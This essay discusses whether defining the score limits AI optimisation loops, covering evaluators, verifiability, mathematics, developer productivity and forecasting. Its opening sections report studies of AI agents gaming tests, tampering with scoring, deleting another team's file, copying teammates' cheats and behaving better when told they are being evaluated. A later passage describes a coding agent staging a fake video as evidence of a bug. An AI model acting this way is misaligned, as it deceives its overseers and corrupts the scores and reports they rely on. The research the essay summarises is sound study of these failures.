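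### Do better-behaved agents need less protection?

If agents never cheated, a company could spend less on guarding its evaluator. Some agents already cheat much less than others. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheated to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or does something it should know is off limits. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

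The middle column below gives results for five models, including figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a report in Ukrainian. The last column shows the chance of at least one cheat in a 100-round search if every round carried the same independent risk.

| Model | Runs with cheating | At least one cheat in 100 rounds |
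|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Over 99.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Almost certain |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Almost certain |

The choice of model matters, but even the lowest cheating rate doesn't make a long search safe, because the loop will keep a cheat if it gets the highest score. The rates are also averages. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%, but a company whose task resembled that scenario would face a much higher risk.

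Models may also behave better in tests than in real use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, with results it describes as very tentative, that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

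Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that a correct program failed, so they could pass it only by writing code that the instructions prohibited. When working alone, 7% of agents did so. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

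Some optimisation loops, including AlphaEvolve, also show the language model earlier programs and their scores. Vaid didn't test such a loop, but the results suggest that one successful exploit could lead to many more.

Rejecting a cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one marked as rejected. A loop should therefore remove exploits from the material it shows to later agents. Warnings also helped. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. When an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test, the number fell to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. Warnings were much less effective once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record.

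Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. In all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted, it reported the faulty test. This is more useful than just not cheating, because people can then correct the evaluator. But good behaviour may not carry over to other models or settings. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

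An honest agent still needs a good score. It can follow every rule and still pick a candidate that scored well by chance, speed up a kernel that hardly affects the whole model, or build a database whose features don't work together. Better behaviour reduces deliberate exploits, but the company needs other remedies for these failures.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Failures it leaves |
|---|---|---|
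| Keeping the evaluator and answers out of reach | The agent changes the score or copies the answers | The score omits part of the goal |
| Fresh inputs | The program stores answers or suits only a fixed set of inputs | The inputs differ from those in real use |
| Hidden check | Gains exist only on the visible tests | Candidates gradually come to suit the hidden cases |
| Measuring winners again | A candidate wins by luck | The same error affects every measurement |
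| Canary cases | Answers leak to the agent | The agent copies only some answers, or cheats in another way |
| Adversarial hardening | The evaluator has loopholes that an attacking agent can find | Other loopholes remain, and the evaluator may reject honest work |
| Choosing agents by hidden scores | Agents learn to suit the visible tests | The hidden scores wear out, and noise can favour a worse agent |
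| Language-model judge | No formula captures the goal | The judge can't see real outcomes, and a search exploits its biases |
| Fixed formula fitted to judgements | A judge is slow, costly or inconsistent | The formula copies the judge's biases and omits some qualities |
| Better-behaved agent | The agent cheats deliberately | The metric is incomplete, luck decides the winner, or a long search finds a rare cheat |

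## Is defining the score the main limit on what such agents can do?

Protecting a score takes up some of the time that an autonomous agent is supposed to save, because people have to collect fresh test cases, check the winners and read any new rules. Writing the score takes up more of that time. The bottleneck claim is that this work limits optimising agents more than the difficulty of finding improvements does.

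To test the claim, we have to compare defining the score with the other steps in the loop. It is the bottleneck if effort spent making it easier raises real gains more than the same effort spent on any other step. A loop achieves nothing without a score, but this doesn't show that defining it is the bottleneck, because a loop also achieves nothing without an agent or if its results never reach a customer.

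### Three weeks, two days and two weeks

Suppose the booking company spends three weeks building an evaluator for its search pages. The agent then searches for two days, and engineers take two weeks to review the winning page, try it on some visitors and release it. Halving the time spent on the evaluator would save 10.5 days, compared with one day for the search and seven for the review, trial and release, so the claim is right about this project.

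The company can use the same evaluator for its next search, and then the answer changes.

| Searches with one evaluator | Total days | Saved by halving evaluator work | Saved by halving search time | Saved by halving deployment time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 10.5 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 53 | 10.5 | 2 | 14 |
| 10 | 181 | 10.5 | 10 | 70 |
| 20 | 341 | 10.5 | 20 | 140 |

Deployment is the bottleneck from the second search onwards. From the eleventh, there is more time to save even in the two-day search than in the evaluator. In practice the evaluator needs some upkeep, because traffic changes and agents find loopholes, but this upkeep is unlikely to take three weeks each time.

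Counting days leaves out how much each release is worth. A fuller account is

real gain per year = releases per year × visible gain per release × share of the visible gain that is real.

Once the evaluator exists, a release takes 16 days. Halving deployment time cuts this to nine, which allows 78% more releases a year. If only half of the visible gain is real, an evaluator that made all of it real would double the real gain, and the score would be the bottleneck again. If 90% is already real, a perfect evaluator would add only 11%. Defining the score can therefore be the main limit on a company's first project but no longer be the main limit by its tenth, unless the score turns out to be misleading.

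### Why many people believe the claim

Aronchick (2026), in *The Loop Is Only as Good as the Metric*, credits the success of autoresearch to its metric and argues that a shortage of good evaluation, rather than of computing power or agents, will stop the method from spreading. His example is a customer-support chatbot. If it is scored on response time, it will give shorter and less helpful answers. If it is scored on how rarely it passes a customer to a person, it will refuse to do so even when it should. If it is scored on customer satisfaction, it will learn to be agreeable rather than accurate.

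He recommends a remedy from Hamel Husain, who teaches engineers how to evaluate AI products. A team reads at least 100 real conversations, noting what went wrong in each, and continues until it finds no new kinds of failure. It then writes a pass-or-fail check for each kind, such as whether the chatbot invented facts about a property. The work is slow and requires people who know the business, but a company that has done it can leave an agent running overnight.

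Aronchick also imagines replacing the metric in Karpathy's agent with the instruction to "make the model better", and predicts that the agent would produce nothing useful. He is surely right, but this shows only that a loop needs a score, not that a somewhat better score would help more than a somewhat better agent.

Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, makes a broader prediction: AI will learn to do every task that is possible to do and easy to check. A Sudoku puzzle takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. A new diet takes a moment to propose and years to test. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to learn:

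- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- a computer can check many solutions at once
- the result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution
- the check can rank solutions, as well as pass or fail them.

He also points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of test cases. Building an evaluator is this kind of work.

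Karpathy holds a similar view. He wrote in November 2025 that a task suits AI if the AI can practise it, which means it can restart the task at will, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a summary of a later talk, reports that he expects AI to be able to automate everything eventually, with verifiability mainly affecting which tasks come first.

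Wei and Karpathy are mostly describing how companies train models, while an optimisation loop uses an already trained model. A check that can be used to reward a model in training can also score candidates in a loop, and Wei's best example, AlphaEvolve, is such a loop. But a model may be good at a task because it was trained on similar ones, and a company using it may still have no way to score its own version of the task.

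The evidence for Wei's law is also weaker than it looks. He argues that nearly all popular AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check benchmarks to compare with. The law is also hard to disprove because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", and a supporter can say of any failure that the task was not yet possible.

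### Mathematics has the check but not the choice of problem

Defining the score is not always the main limit. In mathematics, a proof checker is close to a perfect test of success, yet finding proofs was long hard for computers. Mathematicians have been able to state the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, since 1859, and for most of that time they could have recognised a correct proof. They didn't have one until November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

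The ability to search for a proof changed during those 167 years while the definition of success stayed the same, so by the test above, search was the bottleneck for this problem.

The proof also succeeded without one of Wei's five properties, a graded score. An attempt at a proof either passes the checker or fails, so a loop gets no sign that it is getting closer. Keep-if-better loops are much better suited to mathematical problems that do have a graded score. Wei mentions the search for the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 smaller ones, where a loop can measure each arrangement and keep the tightest.

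A proof checker can't determine which theorems are worth proving. It accepts a proof that 1,000,001 + 1 = 1,000,002 just as it accepts a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an agent scored on the number of theorems it proved would produce endless sums. Generations of mathematicians had decided that the Riemann hypothesis mattered, and Alpöge guided Claude's approach to it. The number of papers that mention a problem could serve as a proxy for its importance, but it is a poor guide to questions that nobody has asked yet.

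### When the score is ready and the search is weak

Software offers similar evidence on a smaller scale. The agents in *INFERENCEBENCH* had a clear score but did worse than an ordinary tuning program, and one of them did much better once the researchers told it to search more methodically. In Magellan, starting from a better policy apparently worked where earlier runs using the same scoring method had failed.

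Karpathy's defence of his method also supports this view. AutoML, the older family of methods that critics compared to autoresearch, had used the same kind of score for years. Kahn quotes Karpathy's reply that one of those methods, which searched for better model designs, was "totally useless by comparison". If he is right, the big advance in 2026 came from improving the search.

The Amazon routing competition is the best counterexample to the view that search is the main limit, because solvers could already find short tours and the large gains came from changing the objective. Either search or the score can be the bottleneck, and a company can find out which by giving a stronger agent the same evaluator. If real results barely improve, the score or the measurement probably needs improving, unless the existing solution is already close to the best possible.

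### When the score exists but takes too long to measure

An advertiser can define incremental profit in one line but may have too few customers to measure the profit from a single ad. Wei's diet has the same problem. Most people would accept "lives longer in good health" as the aim, but each round of the loop would take decades, which is too long to be useful.

People who support the bottleneck claim often count such cases in its favour, because the agent lacks a usable score. That makes the claim broader and less informative, since noise has a different remedy from a poorly defined goal. The advertiser would benefit from reducing the noise, not from more discussion of what the company wants, because the sample size an experiment requires is proportional to the variance. If better data on past purchases halved the unexplained variance in what people spend, the company could test an ad on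 half as many people, or two ads on the same number.

*9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that dividing tasks into easy and hard ones to verify is like dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. In a comment, one reader singles out tasks that are merely expensive to verify and expects AI to automate them much sooner than the others. This is plausible, because money and better simulators can make an expensive check easier to run, but they can't settle a disagreement about what counts as a good result. Some checks can't be sped up, though. A company can rent more computers for a load test, but it has to wait a year to see which customers return in that time.

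### Will learned judges remove the limit?

If a language model can recognise a good result, perhaps nobody needs to write a formula. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that AI is improving quickly at nearly everything, including tasks that people call unverifiable. He sees verifiability as a matter of degree. In his view, the usual training methods still work on tasks that are harder to check, though they take longer, and AI carries over some of what it learns from easy-to-check tasks. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on the harder-to-check tasks, although research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly.

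In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents wrote.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a fixed delay can produce a growing gap. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that, on a set of benchmark tasks, the length of the longest task an AI can handle has doubled every 129 days since 2023, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. Suppose this rate holds for verifiable tasks, and that progress on open-ended tasks is equally fast but two years behind. The agent can then handle verifiable tasks about 50 times as long as the open-ended ones it can handle.

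| | Longest verifiable task | Longest open-ended task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50 hours | 1 hour | 49 hours |
| A year from now | 355 hours | 7 hours | 348 hours |

The delay is still two years, but the difference is seven times as large. The disagreement is about whether the delay is growing, and there is too little evidence so far to tell.

Even if Todd is right, better judges would remove only part of the limit on optimisation loops. A judge that can identify helpful replies could replace a formula for helpfulness. But it would still lack evidence about how people react, as the judge in Park and Choi's sign-up experiment did. Results from many experiments might improve its predictions, but someone would first have to run those experiments.

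### When an organisation can't use what the agent finds

Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of AI's effects on society to depend more on human and organisational change than on technical progress. They are launching a research organisation to study such bottlenecks, so they have an interest in the subject. In medicine, for example, they say AI may speed up drug discovery, but each drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks.

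A clinical trial is also a measurement, because even without a regulator, a company would have to give the drug to patients and wait to learn whether it worked. Kapoor and colleagues ask what prevents more testing by computer simulation, which would be a surrogate like Google's data-centre simulator. Part of what they call an organisational limit is therefore a shortage of fast evaluators that people trust. The rest, such as the time a hospital takes to change its procedures, is unrelated to the score.

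The best data on what happens after an AI tool has done its work come from ordinary software development. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing website. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows how much each measure had risen 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

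| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside a developer | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits (saved edits) | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured |

The study's main result, from adding up each row, is that commits rose by about 180%, projects by about 50% and releases by about 30%. The figures for commits and releases are not quite comparable, because only the 180% includes agents that work alone. Without those agents, commits rose by about 145%, still almost five times the increase in releases.

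Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a weak-link model, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work. Suppose a stage receives A times as much from the stage before it while the human work stays the same. With the values that best fit the autocomplete data, its output grows by a factor of

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

If A is 2, output rises by 43%. If A is unlimited, the first term vanishes, but output rises by only 59% because the people at that stage become the limit. There are five such steps between lines of code and releases, so according to this model even unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10%.

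That ceiling is only a rough estimate, because Demirer and colleagues fitted the model's two values to just five results and call the model highly stylised. The agents have already exceeded it, apparently because they also help with later stages, such as preparing changes for review. As tools take over these stages, the bottleneck moves closer to the release.

The study is observational, and developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular non-AI tool for packaging software. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run, so a busy period could explain part of the AI effect but not most of it. The result for releases is less certain. Releases rose by 29% among users of Claude Code and by 0.2% among users of OpenAI's Codex, and the study can't show whether the tools or their users caused the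 difference. A count of releases also doesn't measure how much each one contains.

App store data support the same conclusion. Between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps appeared each month before agents became common, and about 100,000 a month did by April 2026. But the new apps' total use in their first three months, estimated from the number of ratings, did not increase. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

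### Which explanation does this fit?

The results are evidence against the idea that writing code is the main limit on useful software. They are weaker evidence about optimisation loops, because most of these developers were building features with no numerical score to improve.

The gains shrink in the stages where people review, coordinate and decide, which fits the organisational explanation well. Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, that companies could use smaller teams and move people to the later stages. He also said that some bottlenecks are technical tasks that AI isn't good at, so part of the limit may disappear as agents improve.

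The results also give some support to the bottleneck claim, because reviewing code is a way of judging whether a change is good. A company with better automatic checks might need less review. *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, a programmer's account of working with agents, reports that a process with heavy automatic testing and no human review produced much better software than any review-based process the programmer had seen. This is one person's experience, and the programmer had spent a decade at a company with unusually suitable testing methods. Automatic checks also have to be ones that the agent can't fake. When the programmer asked Codex to prove that a particular edit had caused a bug, it produced a convincing video of the bug, which it had staged in an artificial browser.

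The flat use of new apps has at least two explanations. The developers may have built things that few people want, or people may have no time to discover more apps. Demirer and colleagues say they can't distinguish the two. If the first is right, the missing step was working out what to build, which comes before defining any score.

A more direct experiment would randomly assign teams to get better automatic tests, more reviewers or a stronger agent, at the same cost. Comparing how many changes in each group customers use and still work months later would show which helped most.

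### Deciding, writing down and measuring

Much of the disagreement arises because "defining the score" covers three jobs: deciding what is wanted, writing it down precisely enough for a computer, and measuring each candidate. Which job is hard depends on the problem.

| Problem | Deciding what is wanted | Writing it down | Measuring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster pages or less memory on the booking site | Hard, because there is no agreed exchange rate | Easy, because it takes one weight | Easy |
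| Delivery routes at UPS | Fairly easy, because people could recognise an unworkable route | Hard, because few of the rules existed in writing | Fairly easy once the maps and data were correct |
| Profit caused by an advertisement | Easy | Easy | Hard, because it takes too many customers |
| A proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Already done | Already done | Easy once a proof exists |

Agents can help most with drafting. They already write tests, specifications and simulations, and people can correct a draft more quickly than they can write one. But only someone who knows what the draft should contain can correct it. Malo and colleagues mention a physicist who supervised an agent writing scientific software and found an invalid physical calculation that the numerical tests had missed.

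Deciding is different because the answer may not exist yet. An agent can show the booking company what it would gain and lose with each memory weight, but if the finance and design teams disagree, they still have to choose the weight themselves. That decision may also be quick, taking an hour in a meeting, while the load test that uses the weight might take weeks to build. Work that depends on human values can therefore still be easy to automate.

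Measurement depends most on things outside the agent, such as the number of customers or the time a patient takes to recover. Cheaper computing helps when the evaluator is a program, but very little when the evaluator is a field trial.

### Which work comes first?

Each view of the bottleneck leads to a different prediction about the order in which agents will take over optimisation work.

| Main limit | Work that agents take over first | What would count against the view |
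|---|---|---|
| Defining the score | Work with agreed aims, repeated often enough to reuse an evaluator | With the same evaluators, better agents bring much larger real gains |
| Search | Work where small changes and known methods are enough | Stronger agents find little more with the same score, though better solutions exist |
| Measurement | Software first, then advertising, then medicine | Fields with slow, costly trials advance as quickly as software |
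| The lack of a good judge | Writing, design and planning, soon after judges become reliable | Judges improve on tests, but the changes they approve still fail in use |
| Organisations | Work that one team can change without asking anyone | Large, regulated organisations adopt improvements as quickly as small firms |

All five views predict that agents will speed up a piece of code before they reorganise a hospital, so progress on code can't show which view is right. Cases where the predictions differ are more informative. Mathematics can help distinguish limits on search from limits on defining the score, because a way to check proofs existed long before the proofs did. Advertising can help distinguish problems of definition from problems of measurement. To separate organisational limits from the others, a forecaster could compare two employers with nearly the same scheduling problem and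 the same evaluator, such as a warehouse and a hospital laundry.

How often an evaluator can be reused also affects which tasks are automated first. If an evaluator takes three weeks to build and serves 100 searches, it adds about five hours to each. If it serves one decision, such as where to build a new factory, it adds three weeks, and a person may be able to decide sooner. If the bottleneck claim is right, automation should therefore come early in compilers, advertising platforms and warehouses, where the same problem returns every day, and much later for large one-off decisions, even those with clear financial aims.

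### What should forecasters track?

Forecasts of AI progress often start from benchmarks. A typical example is the finding that the length of tasks leading agents can complete half the time, measured by how long those tasks take people, doubles every 129 days. Every task in the benchmark already had a definition of success, so the trend measures how fast agents improve once a score exists, not whether scores are becoming easier to write. A forecaster who extends the trend to the whole economy assumes that the other steps, including defining success, will keep up.

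Malo and colleagues study whether companies will build software instead of buying it. They suggest tracking each step between ability and economic effect separately, and they say in advance what would count against each step. If agents are improving, the doubling time should not lengthen. If the new software is useful, people should install it. If companies are building instead of buying, they should spend a smaller share of their software budgets on other firms' products.

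So far the early links look much stronger than the later ones. Agents' abilities and the amount of new public software rose sharply around early 2025, but purchased software's share of US software investment still grew. In a McKinsey survey with 1,719 responses, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. The survey did not measure how much money was involved or whether the replacements worked, so the result is an early sign of change and doesn't prove a large shift.

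Companies that run optimisation loops could supply more direct evidence from their own records:

| What to record | What a change would suggest |
|---|---|
| Time from the start of a project to the first score that people trust | If it falls sharply, defining the score is becoming less of a limit |
| Real gain when a new agent uses an old evaluator | If it is large, search was holding the loop back |
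| Time and money needed to evaluate one candidate | If they fall and gains rise, measurement was the limit |
| Share of winning changes that reach customers, and how long they take | If few do, or they take months, the organisation is the limit |

The views also differ on the timing of progress. If search is the main limit, a new model should bring improvements within months to many industries, wherever companies have evaluators ready. If defining the score is the main limit, progress should come industry by industry, as each builds evaluators that its companies can share, and a new model should make little difference in industries without them. If the main limit is organisational, tested but unreleased improvements should accumulate. A forecaster could check for this by asking companies how many of their agents' tested improvements are still waiting for approval.
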